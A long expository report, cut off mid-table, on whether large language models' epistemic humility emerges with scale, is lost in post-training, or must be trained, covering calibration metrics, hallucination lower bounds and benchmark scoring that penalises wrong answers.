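# Whether epistemic humility emerges with scale or must be deliberately trained in large language models

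## What it means for a model to know its limits, and the three claims

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these networks into assistants that answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks. An assistant's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, so readers cannot easily tell them apart. Epistemic humility would help, because a model that has it judges the limits of its own knowledge correctly and acts on that judgement by hedging, declining to answer or checking. The term comes from psychology, where intellectual humility means an awareness that one's knowledge may be incomplete or one's beliefs wrong. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI agents, and counts an agent as humble when it recognises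 uncertainty, acts on it and communicates it.

Researchers disagree about how models come to know their limits. Some think this ability emerges as models get larger, while others think it must be trained deliberately. A third group thinks models have a good deal of it early in training and then lose it. Depending on which view is right, developers could wait for larger models, train the ability directly, or try to preserve what models already have.

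Saying that a model "knows" something need not imply that it has beliefs. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, suggests treating a model's outputs as claims to knowledge and judging how well they are supported, without appealing to mental states. The rest of this report relies only on this sense of "knowing."

### Judging and acting

Humility has two parts, monitoring and control, which psychologists distinguished long before language models existed. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, described human memory as a system with two levels. The object level does the remembering, and the meta-level keeps track of how the remembering is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow of instructions back down, such as to start a search or give one up. Nelson and Narens also pointed out that a mechanism can have the information without being able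 to use it.

In a language model, monitoring means that some signal tracks whether the model's answer is right. Control means that the model's behaviour follows that signal, so the model hedges or declines when its answer is probably wrong.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the link between monitoring and control in 20 models. After each answer, the model had to keep or withdraw it, and Cacioli compared the withdrawal rates for wrong and right answers. Eight models withdrew wrong answers at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher than right ones. Five kept nearly everything, right or wrong. One, DeepSeek R1, withdrew 91 to 99% of its answers even though it got every item right on four of the tasks. Cacioli considers keeping everything consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring, since a model that could not tell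 which answers were wrong would keep everything too. Distinguishing these explanations requires a second measure of the model's confidence that does not depend on its choice to keep or withdraw an answer.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a program wrapped around a model that asks it to assess itself before and after each attempt at a problem, then uses the replies to decide whether to stop, retry or combine attempts. The wrapper thus provides much of the control, based on the model's monitoring of itself.

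### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. One is token probability, the probability that the network assigns to a piece of text at its output layer. Users normally see only the text, not this probability. Another is stated confidence, a number or phrase that the model writes out, such as "80% sure". A third is output consistency, which is how concentrated the answers are when the model is asked the same question many times. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model can have good token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse.

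Whatever the signal, a model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 90%, and 48 of those answers (80%) are right, a gap of 0.10. On the other 40 its confidence is 60%, and 22 (55%) are right, a gap of 0.05. Weight each gap by its share of the answers:

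ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

A perfect score is 0. The score depends somewhat on how one draws the groups, which is one reason not to rely on small differences.

Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The model in the example scores 0.64.

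The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that gives every answer 50% confidence scores 0.25, and the example model scores 0.202.

Now compare it with two other imaginary models that get the same 70 questions right.

| Confidence on the 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
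|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.202 |
| The same, with ten points added to each | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.228 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |

The model in the bottom row always reports its average accuracy as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The model in the middle row is badly overconfident but ranks its answers exactly as well as the model in the top row. That kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to correct by subtracting ten points, but no correction can produce a ranking from the bottom row, where every answer has the same confidence.

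Calibration and discrimination also diverge in real models. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions even though it was overconfident on them. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-70B with a version further trained on human preferences. Calibration error, measured with a root-mean-square variant of ECE, improved slightly from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is about chance.

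Abstention, or declining to answer, is distinct from calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that outputs "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, so a high abstention rate proves little unless we know which questions the model declined. Nor does calibration guarantee abstention. DeVilling imagines a model that has 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, but phrases every reply as a flat "The answer is X." The model is perfectly calibrated, yet it misleads users 30% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models for a link between abstention and calibration, using questions chosen to lie beyond what each model could be expected to know, such as questions about invented entities. Models that abstained more did not reliably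 have better-calibrated confidence on the questions they did answer, though a sample of 14 models could miss a moderate link.

### How models are made

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the network to give higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in a huge corpus of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and is not yet an assistant. If confident answers follow questions in its training data, it learns to produce confident answers.

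Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good responses. Many papers call this stage instruction tuning, though some use that term for all of post-training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known later step. People pick the better of two responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the model then trains to produce responses that this network scores highly. DeVilling argues that raters tend to prefer confident, complete answers, so RLHF rewards sounding sure.

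Scale means the size of a model, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Bigger models are usually also trained with more data and computation.

### The three claims

The size claim is that humility grows as models do. The best argument for it is that judging an answer draws on much the same knowledge as producing one, so a network that learns more about the world should also get better at spotting its own mistakes. The claim's main source is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) makes a similar suggestion based on medical licensing questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability. Steyvers and Peters also think scaling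 up may help.

If the size claim is right, larger models from one family, trained the same way, should be better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones and should decline to answer more selectively, without being trained to do either. The claim becomes doubtful if the improvement disappears once accuracy is held equal, or if confidence estimates improve with size but abstention does not.

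The teaching claim holds that humility has to be trained deliberately. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, give a good reason to expect this. A model that imitates human writing perfectly will also imitate its overconfidence, and most people judge their own knowledge poorly on unfamiliar subjects. When they prompted open models for confidence on open-ended questions, calibration did not improve as the models got more capable, and discrimination improved only slightly. Fine-tuning on about a thousand graded answers beat the prompting methods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, conclude from theory that good predictors of text may need post-training before they stop inventing certain kinds of facts. Kalai and colleagues add that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing.

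A gap that persists at every model size and closes after targeted training would support the teaching claim, provided the benefit carries over to subjects outside the training set. Selective abstention in models that nobody trained for it would count against the claim, as would training that only makes the model hedge more on everything, including its correct answers. If very little training is enough, the model may already have had the judgement and only learned to report it. The teaching claim would then be true of control but doubtful for monitoring.

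The damage claim holds that base models already have much of the ability and that post-training spoils it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) state it most strongly in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. On this measure, base models giving short answers were well calibrated without being trained for it, while models that had been through reinforcement learning were not. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where the base model had excellent calibration on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained version was visibly worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, on average across six models, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and expected calibration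 error (ECE) by 13.1%.

The right test of the damage claim is to measure one model before and after post-training, with the same questions and confidence signal. A drop in discrimination would be the serious finding, because a loss of calibration alone may be no worse than the ten extra points in the table. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions across model sizes, so the damage is not inevitable.

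The word "emergence" causes some confusion between these claims. Nakkiran and colleagues use it for something that appears as a by-product of pretraining, and they explicitly set aside the other common meaning, something that appears as models get larger. Calibration that results from pretraining at every model size supports the damage claim but not the size claim.

The three claims can all be partly true. Monitoring might improve with size while control still needs to be trained, and careless post-training might harm either. The meaning of each result therefore depends on whether it measures monitoring or control.

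### What a comparison of sizes can show

The size claim is hard to test because two models of different sizes rarely differ in size alone. Kadavath and colleagues had an unusually well-matched set of four models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, with the same training setup and the same 850 billion tokens of pretraining. Outsiders can't compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 this way because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or computation. GPT-4's better calibration on medical questions could come from any of these, or from later tuning.

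Cacioli's results differ by model family. On the task built to test self-monitoring, the gap between the rates at which models withdrew wrong and right answers shrank with size in the Qwen models (30, 22, 11 points), grew in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models (17, 22, 28) and stayed near 17 or 18 in Google's Gemma models. This is good evidence against a universal law of scale. But the largest Qwen model was a coding specialist, so Alibaba's tuning may partly explain the decline in that family.

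Larger models get more questions right, and this alone can lower ECE. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every model size, and calibration improved because accuracy rose towards that range. A model that wrote "90% sure" after every answer would look humbler as its accuracy rose towards 90%, even if it had learned nothing about its limits.

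One way around this is to compare models only on questions where they do equally well. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using only the questions on which all three agreed, so that each was right 54% of the time. On these questions, the larger models had worse Brier scores. This is weak evidence, because the three models cover a narrow range of sizes and the questions they agree on are probably not typical.

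## What theory predicts from the training objective

Theoretical analysis avoids the difficulty of comparing models of different sizes. A training objective that rewards a behaviour rewards it at every size, so one can work out in advance whether a larger model would stop showing it.

### Why prediction rewards calibration

Pretraining aims to minimize the model's average log loss, also called cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

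Suppose a certain phrase continues with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" 30% of the time. If the model gives "tea" a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If a context is followed by "coffee" 30% of the time and by another word 70% of the time, a model that gives the other word probability q has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.76 nats at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.61 at q = 0.7. The overconfident model does worse because its loss is very high whenever "coffee" appears. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies.

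*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of their 2025 paper, extends this reasoning to whole statements. If the statements to which a model gives more than some threshold probability make up a larger or smaller share of its output than of real text, slightly scaling their probabilities down or up together will lower the loss, so training still has room to improve. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum. Both are plausible for large networks, but the argument does not prove either for a real training run.

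Truth is not part of the training objective. If 70% of the training texts that complete a sentence about a popular myth repeat the myth, a calibrated predictor gives the myth a 70% probability.

Even if its training text contains no myths, a model that predicts text well can still state falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, but almost every sentence of this kind that a model made up would be false. They also note that calibration on individual tokens means little, because old models that predicted each word from the previous two had it and mostly produced gibberish. They therefore define calibration over pieces of information. The claims that a calibrated model generates with a given probability appear, on average, at that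 same rate in real text.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala asked how often a model that is calibrated in this sense must make things up, even with perfect training data. They assume that every document is true, contains at most one fact and comes independently from a world that does not change. They also assume that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could infer an unseen fact from those in the training data. This covers what a stranger ate last Tuesday but not arithmetic.

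A model cannot know an arbitrary fact that never appeared in its training data. To estimate how much real text consists of such facts, Kalai and Vempala use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, which later papers call the singleton rate. If one training example is removed at random, its fact will be missing from the rest only if that fact appeared exactly once. The singleton rate is therefore roughly the chance that the next example will contain a new fact.

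For example, suppose a corpus has ten birthday statements: five about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two obscure people. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who appear only once, which here is 2/10, or 20%. About one in five further birthday statements should then be about someone whose birthday is not in the corpus.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest result holds with probability of at least 99% over the possible training sets:

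hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when false claims vastly outnumber true ones and the training set is large.

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues adds questions and "I don't know" responses to this setting. Suppose the corpus contains 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people who appear only once. Each person has 364 wrong dates. The bound is now

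error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where N is the number of statements. For a perfectly calibrated model this gives 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. If users ask about people as often as the corpus mentions them, at least 18% of the model's responses are wrong. The size of the corpus matters: with one million statements and the same singleton rate, the bound is only about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can do about as well as the bound allows. In this example, one exists with an error rate of at most 20.1%.

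In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), that model memorises every birthday in its training data. For anyone else, it assigns each date a probability of 1/365 and picks one. Its probabilities exactly reflect what it does not know, but the user sees only a confident date. In the terms used earlier, the model has perfect monitoring but no control. Kalai and Vempala accept that models can often detect their own hallucinations, but say that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text.

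Putting "I don't know" into the training data does not solve this. If 30% of the exchanges about a person's birthday end in "I don't know", a calibrated model gives that reply 30% of the time, whether or not it has memorised the date. That rate reflects what the people who wrote the text didn't know, which need not match what the model hasn't learned. The two might overlap, since people probably admit ignorance more often about obscure subjects, and a model could learn that pattern. The bound already allows for this, because the singleton rate excludes statements that decline to answer.

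### From judging statements to producing them

The main theorem of the 2025 paper covers all kinds of errors, not only invented facts. It links producing statements to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Divide all plausible statements into V valid ones and E errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements from real text and half are errors chosen at random, each error being equally likely. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, and otherwise labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

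error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where the error rate is how often the model generates errors, the misclassification rate is how often it fails the test, and δ measures miscalibration. The proof considers two ways to fail.

1. The model may label an error as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so that is what the mistake adds to the misclassification rate. But the model gave this error a probability above 1/E, so it generates the error more than twice that often.
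2. The model may label valid statements as errors. Say the valid statements that it mislabels make up a share m of real text, and so m/2 of the test. A calibrated model must generate statements from below the threshold about as often as they occur in real text, which is m, give or take δ. Very few of them can be valid, because there are at most V valid statements down there and each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest, at least m − δ − V/E, are errors.

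Adding the two parts gives the bound.

For questions, the paper counts valid and wrong responses to each question separately. Leaving aside "I don't know" answers, suppose that 80% of birthday questions are about people whose dates the model has memorised and 20% are about people who never appeared in its training data. For the unfamiliar people, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, so it fails half of the test items about these people, or 10% of the whole test. The bound is then 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%, which is very close to the model's actual error rate of 364/365 × 20%, or 19.9%.

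Under this approach, the known causes of classification errors, such as missing facts and poor representation of the problem, also explain errors in generation. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The network receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and answered correctly. References to books and articles are harder for the singleton account to explain. Most publications appear many times on the web, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. The 2026 paper suggests that poor representation could be responsible, since a simple database built from the same training data would be more reliable.

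### What the calibration term assumes

The bound weakens as δ grows. For the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of real text.

This requirement is much weaker than a low expected calibration error (ECE), which measures miscalibration across all levels of confidence. A model that gave all plausible statements the same probability would have δ = 0 without distinguishing true statements from false ones. The theorem does not assume that the model is accurate, uses a particular architecture or generates text one word at a time.

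The theorem also does not assume that δ is small. It holds for every model, so a model that makes no errors must have a large δ wherever the test is hard. For example, a model might only repeat birthday statements from its training data, in a world where 20% of new statements concern people it hasn't seen. The statements it repeats make up only 80% of real text, so its δ is 20%, which cancels the bound. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a system that answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. The 2026 paper goes further and says that aligned models should be poorly calibrated.

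That last statement means that the model's output should stop resembling typical text, because typical text rarely admits ignorance where the model is ignorant. A model that declined every unfamiliar birthday question would have a large δ and excellent epistemic humility. The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration, the GPT-4 result on multiple-choice questions, concerns whether the model's confidence in its chosen answer matches its accuracy. Kalai and Vempala present that result as an illustration but acknowledge that it involves a different kind of calibration from theirs, and the theorem gives no reason to welcome the loss of calibration it shows.

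Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the trade-off between calibration and hallucination. They took 20,000 film facts, each a sequence of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and varied how often each fact was repeated. From these they drew 5,000 statements to train a bigram model, which predicts each item only from the one before it. The model then generated 5,000 statements, and any that was not among the true facts counted as a hallucination. Hallucinations rose with the singleton rate. When they held that rate fixed and gave extra weight to some training statements, miscalibration rose and hallucinations fell, as the theory predicts.

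The link between singletons and hallucinations also appeared in large language models that were given the facts in their prompts. However, the main experiment used a bigram model, which is much simpler than a modern language model. A bigram model can combine two true facts that share a name into a false one, so some of its errors come from its crudeness rather than from missing facts. The extra weight reduces errors by making the model repeat what it has seen, and does not teach it to decline to answer.

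### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, since it no longer has to imitate text, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability c of being right, answering earns c points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever c is above zero. A model that guesses 1,000 unfamiliar birthdays would get about three right on average, and so would usually score higher than a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

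By the same reasoning, training on such a score could make a model's probabilities inaccurate. Suppose a base model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and these are accurate. If it samples its answer from them, it is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. If it always gives the top answer, it is right 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward therefore pushes the probability of the top answer towards 100%, although that answer is still right only half the time. In a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala argued that post-training destroys calibration when it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error.

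Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

The 2026 paper tested the incentive on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% in Gemini's case. When the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. So a developer who cares about accuracy rankings has a reason to leave the safeguard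 out. The experiment does not test whether developers make decisions this way.

### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a probability c of being right then earns, on average,

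c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer above the threshold and decline below it. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, one that is 70% likely loses 0.2, and at 75% it makes no difference. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version has 3, and so does *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests whether open models follow such rules.)

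| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 80% confidence | Average score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

Giving t credit for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. The 2026 paper favors this version because it is easier to explain.

Unlike accuracy, this score rewards discrimination. Of the three imaginary models that each get 70 of 100 questions right, one is overconfident. It reports 90% confidence on 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% on the other 40, of which 22 (55%) are right. At t = 0.75 it gives only the 60 answers, and its 48 right and 12 wrong ones earn 48 − 12 × 3 = 12 points. The model that reports 70% confidence on everything declines every question and scores 0, despite its perfect calibration. The model with ten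 points of extra confidence also scores 12, because its weaker answers are at 70% and stay below the threshold. With twenty extra points it would answer everything and score 70 − 90 = −20, because overconfidence lowers the score only when it raises weaker answers above the threshold.

A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for matters much less than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. If a test question doesn't specify how much errors matter, no single policy on when to guess is best, and developers will disagree about the right penalty. Stating a confidence threshold in the question settles this, but it makes the test less realistic, as the 2026 paper concedes, because users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds and still guess when none is given.

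### What the theory predicts about size

The singleton rate is a property of the training data, so adding parameters alone does not change it. A large and a small model trained on the same corpus therefore have the same minimum rate of invented facts, as long as both are calibrated. Extra parameters can still reduce errors that come from representing the problem poorly, which may be why invented references seem easier to fix than invented birthdays.

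A larger corpus leaves fewer facts unknown because it contains and repeats more of them. The singleton rate may fall slowly, though. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant share of the distinct items often appears exactly once, however large the dataset gets. The singleton rate can still fall because it is a share of all statements, not of distinct items, but each enlargement of the corpus also adds new obscure facts. Some facts, such as unpublished birthdays, will not be in any corpus.

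Scale can lower a model's error rate without making it abstain more often. Suppose growth cuts the share of birthday questions that a calibrated base model cannot answer from 20% to 5%. Its overall error rate also falls from about 20% to about 5%, but on the questions it still cannot answer, it picks a date at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365, just as before. It produces "I don't know" only as often as the phrase appears in its training text. A test of whether humility emerges with scale therefore has to measure what models do on the questions they cannot answer, because the theory predicts a falling overall error rate even if abstention does not change.

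In OpenAI's summary of the research, Kalai and colleagues also argue that avoiding hallucinations doesn't require a large model, and that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. For example, a model that knows no Māori can simply decline to answer a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. They add that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

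A model can easily learn the boundary of its knowledge in a subject if it knows nothing about the subject or everything about it. The boundary is hardest to learn when the model knows only part of the subject, as most useful models do for most subjects. Calibration that is easy to achieve may also be useless, because a model can be calibrated by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. This kind of calibration doesn't show whether a small model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones within a subject.

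The theorems describe a simplified setting of arbitrary facts, in which a calibrated model has either memorised a date or spread its probability over all of them, so its confidence always makes clear which. Real models also memorise facts partially. They confuse people with similar names, or get the year right and the day wrong. The theorems do not settle whether larger models are better at detecting such errors, which only measurements can show.

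## Confidence and accuracy in models of different sizes

The claim that calibration improves with model size comes mainly from a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. The study built on the report on Gopher, a large DeepMind model, which described promising calibration on a multiple-choice test, and on results from BIG Bench, a large shared collection of tests, where calibration improved with size. The researchers worked almost entirely with base models. They measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, then had the models judge their own answers, and finally trained them to predict which questions they could answer.

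### Asking a model whether its answer is right

For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers labelled the options with letters and read off the probability the model gave each one. On BIG Bench, calibration in this format improved with size in almost every case. The format mattered a great deal because a model that writes out its answer splits its probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of either wording is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, picked that option too rarely. That is a bad sign for humility, because picking it requires judging that all the other options are wrong, whereas an ordinary question only requires finding the likeliest one.

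Most real questions have no list of options. For these, Kadavath and colleagues used a measure they called P(True), which they obtained in three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt shows the model the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The probability that the network gives to "(A)" is P(True).

With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated, though it still separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them also helped, at least for questions with short answers.

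Kadavath and colleagues compared the accuracy of all answers with the accuracy of those that had a P(True) above 50%. The second figure was much higher, and the gap widened as the models grew. They concluded that models' ability to check answers improves faster with size than their ability to produce them. They also had models of each size judge answers written by models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whichever model was judging. Large models therefore have a harder job than small ones when judging their own answers, but they still did better.

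Larger models did not do better on every measure. On coding and mathematics problems, the Brier score did not improve with size, because the smallest models got almost everything wrong and could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. Output consistency also became a worse signal of correctness on coding problems as models grew. Larger models could solve the same problem with several different correct programs, so variety in their answers no longer meant they were guessing.

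### Asking a model whether it knows

P(True) is estimated for a given answer, whereas P(IK), short for "I know", is the estimated probability that the model will answer a question correctly, made before it has tried. The researchers added an extra output to the network and trained it on trivia questions, sampling 30 answers to each. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so that the network learned to output about 0.67. Because they fine-tuned the whole network, accurate P(IK) estimates do not show that a model has this ability without training.

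P(IK) worked well on new trivia questions and was better calibrated in larger models, but it carried over to other subjects much less reliably. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
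| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Filling in a missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The four training tasks were the first four in the table, so the word problems were new to the model in both cases. On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia ranked questions very well but gave the wrong probabilities. On the story task it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by reporting 50% every time. Larger models transferred better on the three tasks where the researchers compared sizes, so these disappointing figures come from the best of the four models.

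It is also unclear how much P(IK) reflects self-knowledge, since a model could score well by learning which questions are hard in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. On questions only A could answer, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions only B could answer, A's was 41% and B's was 48%. Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points.

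A model that can only tell hard questions from easy ones can still have a high AUROC on questions of mixed difficulty. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions of varying difficulty and a confidence signal that depended only on the difficulty of each question. The signal had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it gave the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

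### The earlier result from image classifiers

The 2022 findings surprised people who knew the literature on neural networks that classify images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) had reported that larger networks were less well calibrated. It compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on small photographs from 100 categories. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Increasing either depth or width alone substantially raised expected calibration error (ECE), even though larger networks can make fewer errors.

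Guo and colleagues offered an explanation for overconfidence in larger networks, though they did not claim to have proved that size causes miscalibration. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by giving those correct classes even higher probabilities. Larger networks can do this more thoroughly, and the extra confidence carries over to new images, where the network still makes mistakes. In one training run, accuracy on new images kept improving while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

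This mechanism requires a network that already gets almost all of its training examples right. Models pretrained on hundreds of billions of tokens rarely reach that accuracy, because nobody can predict most next words with certainty. This is probably why base models did not have the problem.

Guo and colleagues also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes all the probabilities less extreme without changing the network's choice of answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) argues that much of the usual calibration error is a general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough, which can hide other differences between models. So if ECE changes with size, the first thing to check is whether anything besides the average level of confidence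 has changed.

### Accuracy rising towards a fixed confidence

Jianru Shen made that check in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Shen tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a confidence score from 0 to 100 next to each answer. One test, ARC-Challenge, contains school science questions. The other, TruthfulQA, contains questions on which common misconceptions suggest the wrong answer. (In the version Shen used, the right answer was always the first option, so Shen shuffled the options before running anything.)

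ECE fell with size on both tests. These are the results for Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
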